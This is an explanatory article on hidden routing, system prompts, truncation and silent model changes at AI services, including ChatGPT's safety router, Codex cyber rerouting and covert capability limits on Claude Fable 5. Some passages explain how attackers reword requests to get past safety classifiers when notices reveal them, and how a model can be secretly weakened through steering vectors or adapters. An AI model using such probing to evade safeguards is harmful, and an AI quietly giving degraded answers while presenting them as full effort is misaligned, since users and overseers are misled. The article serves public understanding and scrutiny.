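# Hidden model routing, system prompts and model changes: what users of AI services can know

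## What stands between a user and a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people don't run one themselves but use one through an AI service such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or through another company's product with a model built in. They see a product name, a text box and an answer. Software between the user and the model selects which model answers, adds instructions before the user's words, sets how much of the conversation the model reads, and checks the text going in and out. The companies that control this software can change any part of it from one day to the next, and the screen may look the same afterwards.

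More than one company can be involved in producing a single answer. The developer trains the model. The provider runs the model and serves its answers, and may be a different company from the developer. Anyone with suitable hardware can provide an open-weight model, which is one whose developer has published the files needed to run it. A reseller sells access to models that other companies run. The deployer builds a product on a model and writes the model's instructions, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. One company often fills several of these roles. With ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI is the developer, provider and deployer.

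### The path of one message

Suppose a user who has been editing a letter with a chatbot types "Can you shorten the second paragraph?" *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) describes a typical workflow in which the app puts this message in a request and sends it, with credentials that identify the account, to an endpoint, the network address where the service accepts requests. The model retains nothing between messages, so the request must also include the earlier conversation, with the new message at the end.

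The app puts a system prompt before the conversation. This is a set of instructions that the user does not normally see. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system prompt that calls for healthy recipes. The user asks only what to cook, and the model suggests healthy dishes. The app may also add material about the user. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

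Filters then examine the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the filters on Fable models check everything the model would read, so a passage in a file or a search result can cause a harmless question to be blocked. The service may refuse a blocked request or hand it to another model, which is called a fallback. If a service offers several models, software called a router also decides at about this point which one will answer each request. The order of these steps differs between services.

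Next, the request has to fit in the context window, which is the most text a model can read for one answer. The window is measured in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* equates 128,000 tokens with roughly 200 pages. The user gets only part of this space. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Pricing* listed a window of 27,000 tokens for the free version of ChatGPT, with room for about 12 pages of the user's own input. At the same rate, 27,000 tokens is about 42 pages, so about seventy percent of the window was for system instructions, memories, internal processing and the answer.

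The request now reaches a server. A model consists of weights, billions of numbers set during training that determine how likely each token is to follow a given text. A snapshot is one fixed version of those weights, usually marked by a date or version number. The provider may store the weights at lower numerical precision, using 8 or 4 bits per number instead of the developer's 16. This practice, called quantization, makes the model cheaper to run and can change its answers.

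The server uses the weights and the request to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the server in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Some providers return the logarithms of these probabilities, called log probabilities (about −0.51 for 0.6), to programs, but a person using a chat app rarely sees them. Because the draw is random, an unchanged model can answer the same question differently, so a different answer is not in itself a sign that anything has changed.

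Other filters can check the answer while it is being generated and stop it partway. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, if a deployer has turned on fallback and the answer is arriving word by word, a second Claude model then continues from what the first has already written, so a single answer can come from two models.

Last, the app shows the answer under a label. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, in early December 2026 the menu entry "GPT-6" referred to GPT-6 Sol at most settings and to GPT-6 Astra at the "Pro" setting. People on the free plan were getting a third model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

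The configuration is everything on this path, apart from the weights, that shapes an answer: the system prompt, sampling settings, amount of reasoning, context limit, filters and tools.

### Four practices

A chatbot that turns curt overnight may be running on a smaller model or a new snapshot of the same one, may have a new instruction to be brief, or may have lost the first half of the conversation. These causes look much alike to the user, but they take different evidence to identify and have different remedies.

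When a service routes a request to another model, the user sees the usual product name and perhaps a faster, shorter answer, but not which model wrote it or why the router chose that model. When OpenAI put a router into ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users took GPT-5 for a single model, as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. It was a set of models, some weaker and cheaper than others. Two people with identical screens may get different models at the same moment, according to TechRadar's spring 2026 article *ChatGPT might not be using the model you think*. An employer can also make the choice for its staff, because OpenAI gave workspace administrators in ChatGPT Enterprise a switch that sends reasoning requests in the automatic mode to a smaller model. Routing differs from substitution, in which the customer asks for one model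 by name and the provider serves another.

If users notice undisclosed instructions at all, they notice them as a tone, a refusal, or a subject the chatbot keeps avoiding. They cannot see the wording or who wrote it. It is publicly known that system prompts exist, and some companies publish part of theirs. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that other chats use other, unpublished versions. Asking the chatbot for its instructions may not work. Neumann and colleagues found that Microsoft's Azure service suggested a system prompt to deployers that told the model to politely decline to reveal its rules. Like system prompts, stored memories can steer an answer. ChatGPT may list the sources of personal context below a reply, but OpenAI cautions that the list may not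 show every factor.

When a provider changes a model or its configuration without announcing it, the name stays the same but refers to something different, and users may not notice. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to make its tone more measured, both in ChatGPT and for developers. It kept the name and described the update in its release notes, which did little for users who don't read them. Some names are tied more firmly to a snapshot than others. Starting with the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic ties each model identifier to one snapshot and releases any update under a new identifier, whereas some short names for older models point to the latest dated snapshot. This commitment helps developers whose programs specify an identifier. Anthropic updates the system prompt in the Claude apps separately, from time to time.

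Truncation is the dropping of part of a conversation or file so that the rest fits the context window. It is perhaps the easiest to miss, because the user still sees the full text on the screen. Chat interfaces can drop the oldest text as new text comes in, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, while a program that sends too long an input to Anthropic directly gets an error message. In ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI gives the model only the first 110,000 tokens of a long document and puts the rest in a search index. At the same rate of tokens per page, the model would receive a 300-page contract up to about page 172, and a clause on page 250 would reach it only if a search retrieved it. OpenAI adds that these details may change without notice. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a gentler method, which replaces older turns with a summary. The conversation can then continue, but the model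 no longer has the original wording.

Companies have ordinary reasons for these practices. The most capable models are slow and expensive, and many questions do not need them. Choosing among providers also saves money. Li, He and colleagues calculated that it lowered the cost of one open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, by 37.8 percent compared with buying from the official source (*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, 2026). Safety is another reason. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025) that the service might move sensitive and emotional conversations to models better suited to them. System prompts can contain know-how and safety rules, so disclosing them can help competitors and people trying to get around the rules (*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, 2025). Companies also change services to repair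 them. After GPT-5 launched, OpenAI said that it had fixed faulty routing.

### Who knows what

Even the deployer often does not know exactly what it is selling. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe a customer-service chatbot for which one organization supplies the model, another hosts it, and a third adds safety filters and company knowledge. Each can generally see only the parts it manages. The developer knows the weights but may not know what products people build on them. The provider knows which snapshot it is running and at what precision. A reseller knows which provider it picked but has to rely on that provider for information about the rest. The deployer knows its own system prompt and any data returned with the answer, and the user knows what he or she typed.

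Deployers can receive different services under the same model name. Li and colleagues examined a Chinese marketplace for open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025 and counted 29 providers, of which 23 offered DeepSeek-V3.1. They argue that a customer buys a combination of model variant, provider, context limit, price, speed, reliability and date, which the model name alone does not identify. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving what a provider has run, lists what could differ behind an endpoint without the deployer seeing it: a smaller model at busy times, lower precision, a shorter context window, a system prompt that costs less to run, less reasoning, or a stored answer to a similar earlier question. The list is not evidence that any given provider does these things, but a deployer that receives only text cannot readily rule them out.

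The French government runs compar:IA, a site where the public can compare language models and where researchers gather French-language prompts and preferences. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the site's team cannot verify whether a proprietary model's answer comes from the model alone or also involves routing, tools or other processing. Some hosts of open-weight models, notably those reached through the reseller OpenRouter, may serve lower-precision versions without explicitly disclosing it. The site's open-weight models also ran at first without system prompts, while the proprietary ones typically came with default instructions. A visitor's preference for one answer over another may therefore reflect the host or the system prompt as much as the model.

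Instructions also accumulate in layers. The provider's come first, the deployer adds its own without seeing them, and the user sees neither. Neumann and colleagues conclude that in some chains no single party is well placed to know the full set. Providers sometimes document their additions. For example, Anthropic discloses that with Claude Haiku 4.5 it adds the available token budget to the system prompt of every request.

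These gaps matter most when something goes wrong. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee writing "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a workplace support chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another company's classifier labels the result a mental health crisis, the model replies as if to a crisis, and a formal report goes on file. Every component may have worked as its owner intended, and it is hard to say who should fix the mistake. A deployer with a duty to explain its system's decisions also cannot examine a model further up the supply chain as it could its own, so it must base its explanation on those of other companies. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) argues that this makes the resulting explanation less and less dependable.

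### General disclosure and per-request notice

Companies can tell users about these practices through general disclosure, which is a published statement that a practice exists, or through a per-request notice, which is a message or data field telling a user that the practice affected a particular answer. For example, the deployer of a tax-advice app might send some questions to a cheaper model in the busy weeks before the filing deadline and state on its help page, "At busy times a smaller model may answer some questions." A user who asks whether she can deduct the cost of a home office could then learn that a smaller model might have answered her, but not whether one did. If the app instead prints "A smaller model answered this question" under the reply, she knows that one did, and can ask again the next morning or call an accountant.

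Real services use both general disclosure and notices about particular answers. OpenAI's help page on its current models gives a general disclosure that after a user reaches a limit, "ChatGPT may continue with another available model". When a filter moves a conversation off a Fable model in Anthropic's own apps, a notice appears and the answer is labelled with the name of the model that wrote it. Deployers who use Anthropic's models in their own products receive this information as data and have to know where to find it. If the switch happens partway through an answer that is arriving word by word, the start of the answer still names the requested model, and a later marker names the replacement. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send further requests in that conversation straight to the replacement. Those answers name the model but have no marker showing that a switch took place.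 The deployer's app determines whether the user sees any of this.

Some arrangements fall in between. Turley said in the statement about sensitive conversations that ChatGPT would identify the active model "when asked". This gives information about a particular answer, but only to users who already suspect there is something to ask about.

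## Requests sent to a model the user did not choose

A router uses a classifier, a program that reads a request and estimates how likely it is to belong to some category, such as "needs long reasoning" or "asks for help with a cyberattack". The router sends the request to one model if the estimate is above a threshold the company has chosen, and to another model if it is not.

The threshold determines how much quality the company gives up for faster, less expensive answers. Suppose an answer costs 10 cents from a large model and 1 cent from a small one. The classifier scores each request by how likely the small model is to do worse. Sending 1,000 requests to the large model costs $100. If the company sends only the 300 highest-scoring requests there, it pays $37, and if it raises the threshold so that only 100 qualify, it pays $19. The 200 requests between the two thresholds now get faster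 answers that may be worse, but the users' screens look the same.

The Auto setting in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, chooses a model based on the complexity of the request and which models are available at that moment, within the limits of the user's plan and policies, according to GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026). The same question can therefore go to different models on different days.

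A safety filter works in the same way, but the company is trading risk against false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a filter that catches 95 percent of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest will flag, on average, 9.5 dangerous requests and 19.8 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the requests the router moves are harmless. This happens despite the low error rates because harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1. If only 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, about 95 percent of the alarms would be false.

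A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous requests through. If the filter caught 80 percent of the dangerous requests and wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of the others, the router would move about 13 requests, 5 of them harmless. The filter would miss two dangerous requests, instead of an average of 0.5.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the default for all logged-in ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described it as "a single auto-switching system". Paying users could still choose between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking, but OpenAI removed GPT-4o, o3 and other older models from the menu without warning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told reporters that the old menu was a "very confusing mess", according to Goldman. OpenAI disclosed the router in its launch post and listed the variants behind the name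 in the system card, a technical document that accompanies a new model and that few ordinary users read.

Complaints filled ChatGPT's largest Reddit forum almost at once. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how some people had lost a working routine and suspected that the router was sending all their questions to cheaper models. Others missed GPT-4o itself. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user called the launch a bait-and-switch and said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

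The router had also malfunctioned. According to *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5 Faults and Restores GPT-4 Access*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, OpenAI found a bug in the "autoswitcher" that had sent some queries to weaker models. Some of the people who complained of poor answers were therefore right, but they could not tell from the screen whether a query had gone to a weaker model because of a fault or because OpenAI was saving money. Specialists could only guess at the router's design. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign whose laboratory studies routers, told Goldman he thought GPT-5's router sometimes split one query among several models, though he could not confirm it. That would explain small contradictions within an answer.

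OpenAI retreated within days. On Sunday 10 August, Altman said that GPT-4o would return, that users would get more reasoning, and that ChatGPT would begin to show which model was answering. By Tuesday the menu had "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" settings, as Zeff (2025) reported in *ChatGPT's model picker is back, and it's complicated*. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reported that GPT-4o was back for all paying users and that Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew it. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though programs could still use the model directly. The company had announced the date fifteen days earlier, on 29 January. Platformer had argued in August that people deserved at least several months' notice.

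### The safety router of September 2025

Seven weeks after Altman promised to display which model was answering, users discovered that ChatGPT was switching models without showing it. OpenAI had given some warning in a blog post of 2 September, which described sending conversations that showed "acute distress" to reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). On 27 September users reported that ChatGPT was also sending messages with no sign of distress to a model that OpenAI had not documented.

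Users found evidence of the rerouting in technical data that came with the answers but did not appear in the chat window. One user, Lex, examined 48 exchanges and published the results the next day. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) reproduces three fields from this data, which show that an automatic switcher was on, that it had determined which model answered, and that this model was "gpt-5-chat-safety". GPT-5 answered when Lex wrote "Distil that last reply for me", but the safety model answered when Lex praised the chatbot and used the name Lex had given it, writing "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me".

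The data fields are good evidence that the switch happened, but there is less evidence for what triggered it. Lex infers that it was warmth towards the chatbot, but the two messages differ in both the praise and the name, and the conversation before them could also have affected the score. Lex was a strong critic of the router and tested it in conversations with a persona, so the sample cannot show how often switches happen in ordinary use. The news site The Decoder reports that other users confirmed similar switches and identified another model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", that seemed to answer when a prompt might be asking for something illegal.

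In a 28 September reply reproduced by Willison, OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed that the company was testing a safety router. Turley said it acted on one message at a time, so a conversation could go back to the model the user had chosen. Turley described the triggers as "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader category than acute distress, but did not offer users a notice under affected answers or a way to switch the router off. Paying subscribers were especially angry, and one called the menu of models "basically UI theater", as quoted in Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

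On 3 October OpenAI began sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, when the user had selected Auto or any model without reasoning. It had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognize distress and point people to crisis services, and now judged it as good as GPT-5 Thinking for such conversations. The change made answers faster, but someone who had selected GPT-4o could still get a GPT-5 model when the difference in manner mattered most to them. OpenAI repeated that ChatGPT would identify the active model when asked.

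### Free users lose the router

In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic routing for users on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. Their requests then went to GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they chose a reasoning model themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. OpenAI made the change quietly, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED.

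Shortly after the August launch, Altman said that the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. Because reasoning models cost more to run, the increase among free users is evidence against the suspicion that the router existed only to push people towards cheap models. The Plus increase is harder to interpret, because OpenAI also raised the limits on reasoning in the same days and some subscribers may have selected it themselves.

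OpenAI told WIRED that it removed the router because users on the two plans preferred the ordinary chat. A person familiar with the matter said that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, since a reasoning model can take minutes to answer. The router also cost OpenAI more money. These explanations could all be true. After the removal, free users with hard questions again got quick answers by default, much as they had before August, and had to know that reasoning models existed to ask for one.

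With this change, OpenAI also stopped transferring messages on these plans to another model when they showed distress. OpenAI said the transfers were no longer needed because GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on its safety tests.

### Codex and the suspicion of cyber misuse

Codex, OpenAI's tool for writing software, lets users pick a model by name. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for grading dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, warned that classifiers looking for suspicious activity might affect developers doing security work. It did not mention that these developers' requests might go to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model.

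On 12 February, a subscriber noticed that Codex, which had worked normally in the morning, had become much slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on the program's logs, saw that "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" had completed a response, and posted the log entry to the forum Hacker News under the title *Ask HN: GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). The problem later came back, even after the subscriber had verified their identity with OpenAI, the step OpenAI offered for regaining access.

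OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* states that classifiers sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI expected to affect "a very small portion of traffic". When OpenAI wrote the page, only the latest alpha (early-test) version of Codex's command-line program displayed a message about rerouting. OpenAI said the other versions would follow "in the next few days". Until then, most users could learn of a switch only from logs that few people open. OpenAI acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes flag legitimate work and asked users to report it.

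Besides these expected errors, a bug had caused OpenAI to flag some users who should not have been under suspicion at all, according to a commenter in a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter. The commenter wrote that OpenAI appeared to have fixed the bug. The account rests on that comment, which does not include the number of affected users.

OpenAI was also applying many of its checks to whole accounts, though it planned to switch to checking single requests in most cases. The difference is large for heavy users. If a filter wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless requests, independently of one another, a developer who sends 100 of them in a day has an 87 percent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The developer loses about two good answers if each flag affects only its own request, but may lose the chosen model for everything if flags accumulate against the account,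 as they could in Codex.

Notices were more widespread by April, when Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, described messages in both the command-line program and the app, along with a model name in the logs. One banner quoted there mentioned flags for possible cybersecurity risk and slower responses, but not a different model. False alarms continued, with dozens of reports on Codex's public issue tracker involving work such as login code, network protocols and, in one case, tidying up a user interface. The gap between the models had also grown, since a user who selected the newer GPT-5.5 could still end up with GPT-5.2.

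*Feat: add model reroute notification* made the notice generic on purpose, so that it could later cover other reasons for rerouting, such as capacity planning. Codex could therefore use it to tell users if OpenAI ever moved their requests to save capacity, but this does not establish that OpenAI has done so.

OpenAI treats developers who send requests to its models from their own programs differently. The November 2026 version of OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error with the code "cyber_policy" and a possible temporary loss of access, without a switch to a weaker model. The error interrupts the program, but the developer knows at once that something has happened.

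### DeepSeek's redirected names

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that also serves its models to other companies, announced in advance that it would redirect requests. In its launch notice for V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek (2026) wrote that from 04:00 UTC on 14 September all requests for "deepseek-v4-pro" would go to V4.1 Flash, at that model's lower price, until V4.1 Pro was released. Customers also received an email, which lionkor (2026) posted as *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*. The stated reason was that V4.1 Flash had surpassed V4 Pro on all key measures.

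This would have been an announced substitution, in which programs written for V4 Pro kept running under the old name but got their answers from a smaller model. Developers objected that they would have to test their products again. One who ran education software said that every new model followed safety instructions a little differently and so needed a new review, according to The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026). DeepSeek's own scores support the objection, since V4.1 Flash did better than V4 Pro on several programming tests (90.6 against 87.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example) but worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions (36.8 against 42.7 without tools).

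DeepSeek did not go ahead with its plan for V4 Pro. It wrote in its *Change Log* that "in response to user demand" it would keep the model available after 14 September, with billing unchanged. Yotta Labs (2026), a vendor that follows model prices, reports that DeepSeek made this decision before the deadline. DeepSeek did retire two less prominent models, V4 Flash and an experimental version that could read images, and "temporarily" sends requests for either name to V4.1 Flash.

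DeepSeek's documentation makes this history hard to follow. On 10 September, The AI Downside cited the change log as the source for the V4 Pro redirection, but the log's entry for that date now contains the decision to keep the model. In early November, the launch notice still announced the redirection, so a developer who read only that notice would have believed that V4 Pro was gone.

DeepSeek has changed the model behind a name before. Its change log lists at least ten successive versions that "deepseek-chat" referred to between May 2024 and April 2026. Anyone who chose that name was in effect choosing whatever version DeepSeek considered current, whereas "deepseek-v4-pro" looked like the name of one particular model.

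### How often requests moved

Reports from affected users can show that a practice existed, especially when they include logs and the company then confirms them, as OpenAI did for the safety router and for Codex. They seldom show how common the practice was, because users who got the model they picked, or who didn't notice a switch, had no reason to post.

The number of reports leaves wide uncertainty about how many users were affected, because the share of affected users who filed one is unknown. Suppose that Codex had 100,000 users and 50 of them reported false alarms. If everyone affected filed a report, the problem affected one user in 2,000, but if only one in a hundred did, it affected one in 20.

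The companies have the counts but have published few of them. Altman's percentages measure the use of reasoning models, not mistakes. OpenAI's phrase "very small portion of traffic" covers all the Codex requests that were moved, so it doesn't show how many of them were harmless. In the example of 1,000 requests, the router moves less than 3 percent of them but is wrong about two thirds of those it moves.

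### Routing and notices in late 2026

ChatGPT's menu has changed again since these disputes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October 2026 assigned GPT-6 Luna to the Free and Go plans, but OpenAI's help page on current models lists GPT-5.6 Luna for Go users who select "Think". Go users therefore have to check the documentation to learn which Luna model each option uses, and the assignment can change between visits.

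Usage limits can also change the model. In mid-2026 Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours, after which OpenAI moved their chats to a smaller version until the limit reset. Since March, paid users who used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking had been getting GPT-5.4 mini, which they could not select from the menu. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, also in March, chats begun with it continued automatically on newer models. OpenAI announced each of these arrangements in its documentation, but TechRadar found in spring 2026 that ChatGPT might not identify the model that had produced a particular answer.

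With GPT-5.5, users could change a setting to turn off automatic switching between Instant and Thinking. This helps people who object to the router's choices about effort, but the fallback after a usage limit is a separate mechanism.

Codex has per-request notices for its cyber checks, much as Anthropic's apps do for Fable models. GitHub, by contrast, used its status page to report rerouting during an outage on 20 July 2026. The supplier of GPT-5.3 Codex was returning errors, and GitHub (2026) posted that it was automatically rerouting Copilot traffic. GitHub did not specify in that update whether the traffic went to another model or to another host of the same model, and programmers would have had to read the status page to know about the rerouting.

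### The case for automatic routing and the objections to it

Most people do not know that the models behind a chatbot differ, and many who do know cannot tell which one suits their question. This is the best argument for a router, and Altman's figures partly support it: when free users had to select a reasoning model themselves, fewer than 1 percent did. A safety router can also bring a more careful model into a conversation when a person in distress needs it. Routing helps the provider too. Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, told Goldman that a system of several models lets a company upgrade one part without disturbing the rest. Jiaxuan You added that older models remain good enough for questions whose answers do not change, so routing avoids wasting the money already spent on training them.

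Different objections call for different remedies. Many users of the safety router resented the secrecy, and a label under each affected answer would address much of their complaint. Platformer recommended that companies let users choose the model and, where that isn't possible, at least show which model is in use. It argued this partly because a company that pays for the computing has reason to prefer the cheapest model, which gives users little reason to trust the company. A label would let users judge an answer knowing which model gave it. It might also show attackers which requests trip a filter, but OpenAI accepted that risk when it put notices into Codex.

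A label helps less when people need one particular model. The Codex subscriber who has paid for GPT-5.3-Codex still gets weaker code from GPT-5.2, and another commenter in the thread started by usefulposter said that charging for the better model in such a case was stealing. DeepSeek's plan would at least have charged less for the weaker model. But a developer who has tested a product on V4 Pro may prefer an error to a cheaper answer from an untested model, because an error lets the developer decide what to do.

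Unlabeled switches between models may become harder for users to notice as models improve. When OpenAI announced changes to GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, it wrote that it was making the tone of quick and slow answers more similar, so that moving to higher effort would feel like the model taking extra time. This makes ChatGPT more pleasant to use, but it also removes the sudden change in manner that first led people to suspect routing in 2025.

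## The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it would make Claude Fable 5, its new model, give worse answers to a small share of requests without telling users. This would have been harder to trace than routing because the model the user had chosen would still answer. When a router moves a request, a different model answers, and its name may appear in a log.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Claude Mythos 5. The two have the same weights but different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners who defend critical software, while Fable 5 went to the general public with new classifiers. The classifiers were designed to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) and the development of the most advanced ("frontier")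 language models.

### Visible fallback and hidden weakening

Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation in place of Claude Fable 5. In its launch post, Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened and reported that it did not happen in more than 95 percent of sessions. Nathan Lambert, an open-model researcher, quotes the post in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

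Outsiders could measure how much the visible fallback lowered Fable 5's performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent and Fable 5, which has identical weights, scored 84.3 percent. Anthropic reported that 20.9 percent of Fable 5's trials had triggered a safeguard and continued with Opus 4.8, which scored 82.7 percent by itself. Anyone who repeated the test could count the switches and see why Fable 5 scored lower than Mythos 5.

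Anthropic treated requests about frontier model development differently. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the first version of the card, in which Anthropic wrote that the safeguards for these requests "will not be visible to the user" and that it would limit how effective Fable 5's help was instead of falling back to another model. Its examples of affected work were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips.

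Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. The effect on those few customers could still be heavy. If they made up 0.1 percent of organizations and sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would affect about 30 percent of their requests. If they sent ten times the average, it would affect about 3 percent.

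### How to weaken a model while it runs

In the first card Anthropic named prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as examples of its methods.

Prompt modification changes the text that the model reads. Software might add an instruction to give only general advice, or remove technical details from the request. The user's screen still shows the original words.

A steering vector changes a model's internal calculations. As the model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. To make a steering vector, v, researchers can average the activations for texts that show some trait and subtract the average for texts that do not. While the model writes an answer, software adds αv to its activations, where α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the answer towards the trait, and a negative α pushes it away.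 If the trait were technical detail about training systems, a negative α could make the answer vaguer.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. In a common version, the server adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, to a large table of weights, W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536, or about 0.4 percent as many. A provider could train such an addition to make the model's answers worse on one subject and switch it on only for flagged requests.

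With any of these methods, the answer could still carry the name Fable 5. The model name in the technical data exposed ChatGPT's safety router and the Codex rerouting, but it would not have exposed these limits. Asking the model would not have helped either, because it can give its name correctly while software weakens its answers.

Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers had found Fable 5 quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. This conflicts with the first card, in which Anthropic ruled out switching models for these requests. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, the protests also centered on a paragraph in the 319-page card, not on weakened answers that users had caught.

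In Section 7.6 of the revised card, which covers the model's welfare, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of these methods caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in copies of Mythos 5. The version it launched did not increase apparent distress compared with the model without the safeguard, but this comparison does not show how much worse the answers became.

### Objections to the secrecy and to the limit

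On Interconnects, Lambert objected mainly to the secrecy. Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, though they were frustrating, and asked why it had not built one for AI research too. Lambert wrote that a model "that gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned AI". Because Anthropic was open about its other safeguards, Lambert thought the hidden one looked more like a way to protect the company's lead over competitors.

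Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, worried about the credibility of AI safety. Goldman quotes him as writing that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as hype to justify monopolistic behavior. Anthropic used the phrase "competitive use safeguards" in the heading of Section 7.6, which fits Ball's and Lambert's suspicion. But the phrase could also refer to Anthropic's terms of service, which already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

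Other critics objected to the limit itself. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, said that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more unequal. Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, warned that the limit would hold back the AI side of research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic's examples were much narrower, so the danger to medical research depends on how often the classifier would have made mistakes or how much of that research involves building large models.

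Anthropic limited Fable 5 because it thought the model might help other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. It admitted in the card that it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Telling users about the limit would not settle the disagreement with Howard, who thinks concentrating the technology in one company is the greater danger.

### The argument that users can probe visible safeguards

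Anthropic both defended the secrecy and apologized for it in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that people can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, which takes time. Invisible safeguards, it said, could be aimed more narrowly, so it could release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

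The blog post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains the reasoning for hiding the limits. If a notice appears every time a request triggers the classifier, an attacker can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. To catch the reworded requests, the company has to broaden the classifier, which then flags more harmless requests too. Without a notice, the attacker doesn't know which wording worked, so the company can keep the classifier narrow.

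Suppose 1 rewording in 10 gets past the classifier. With a notice, the attacker learns the result from a single request and needs about 10 attempts on average. Without a notice, the attacker must judge by the quality of the answers. Suppose also that code written at full strength passes the attacker's tests 80 percent of the time and weakened code passes 60 percent. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence then takes about 30 answers per wording, or about 300 in all. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, 300 answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $30.

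In this example secrecy makes probing 30 times as expensive, but a company that trains frontier models can easily afford it. Secrecy would work better for chip design, where it may take months to find out that advice was poor. Still, secrecy protects least against a well-funded organization that can run many tests. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said its main targets were foreign adversaries, against whom banning individual accounts is almost useless.

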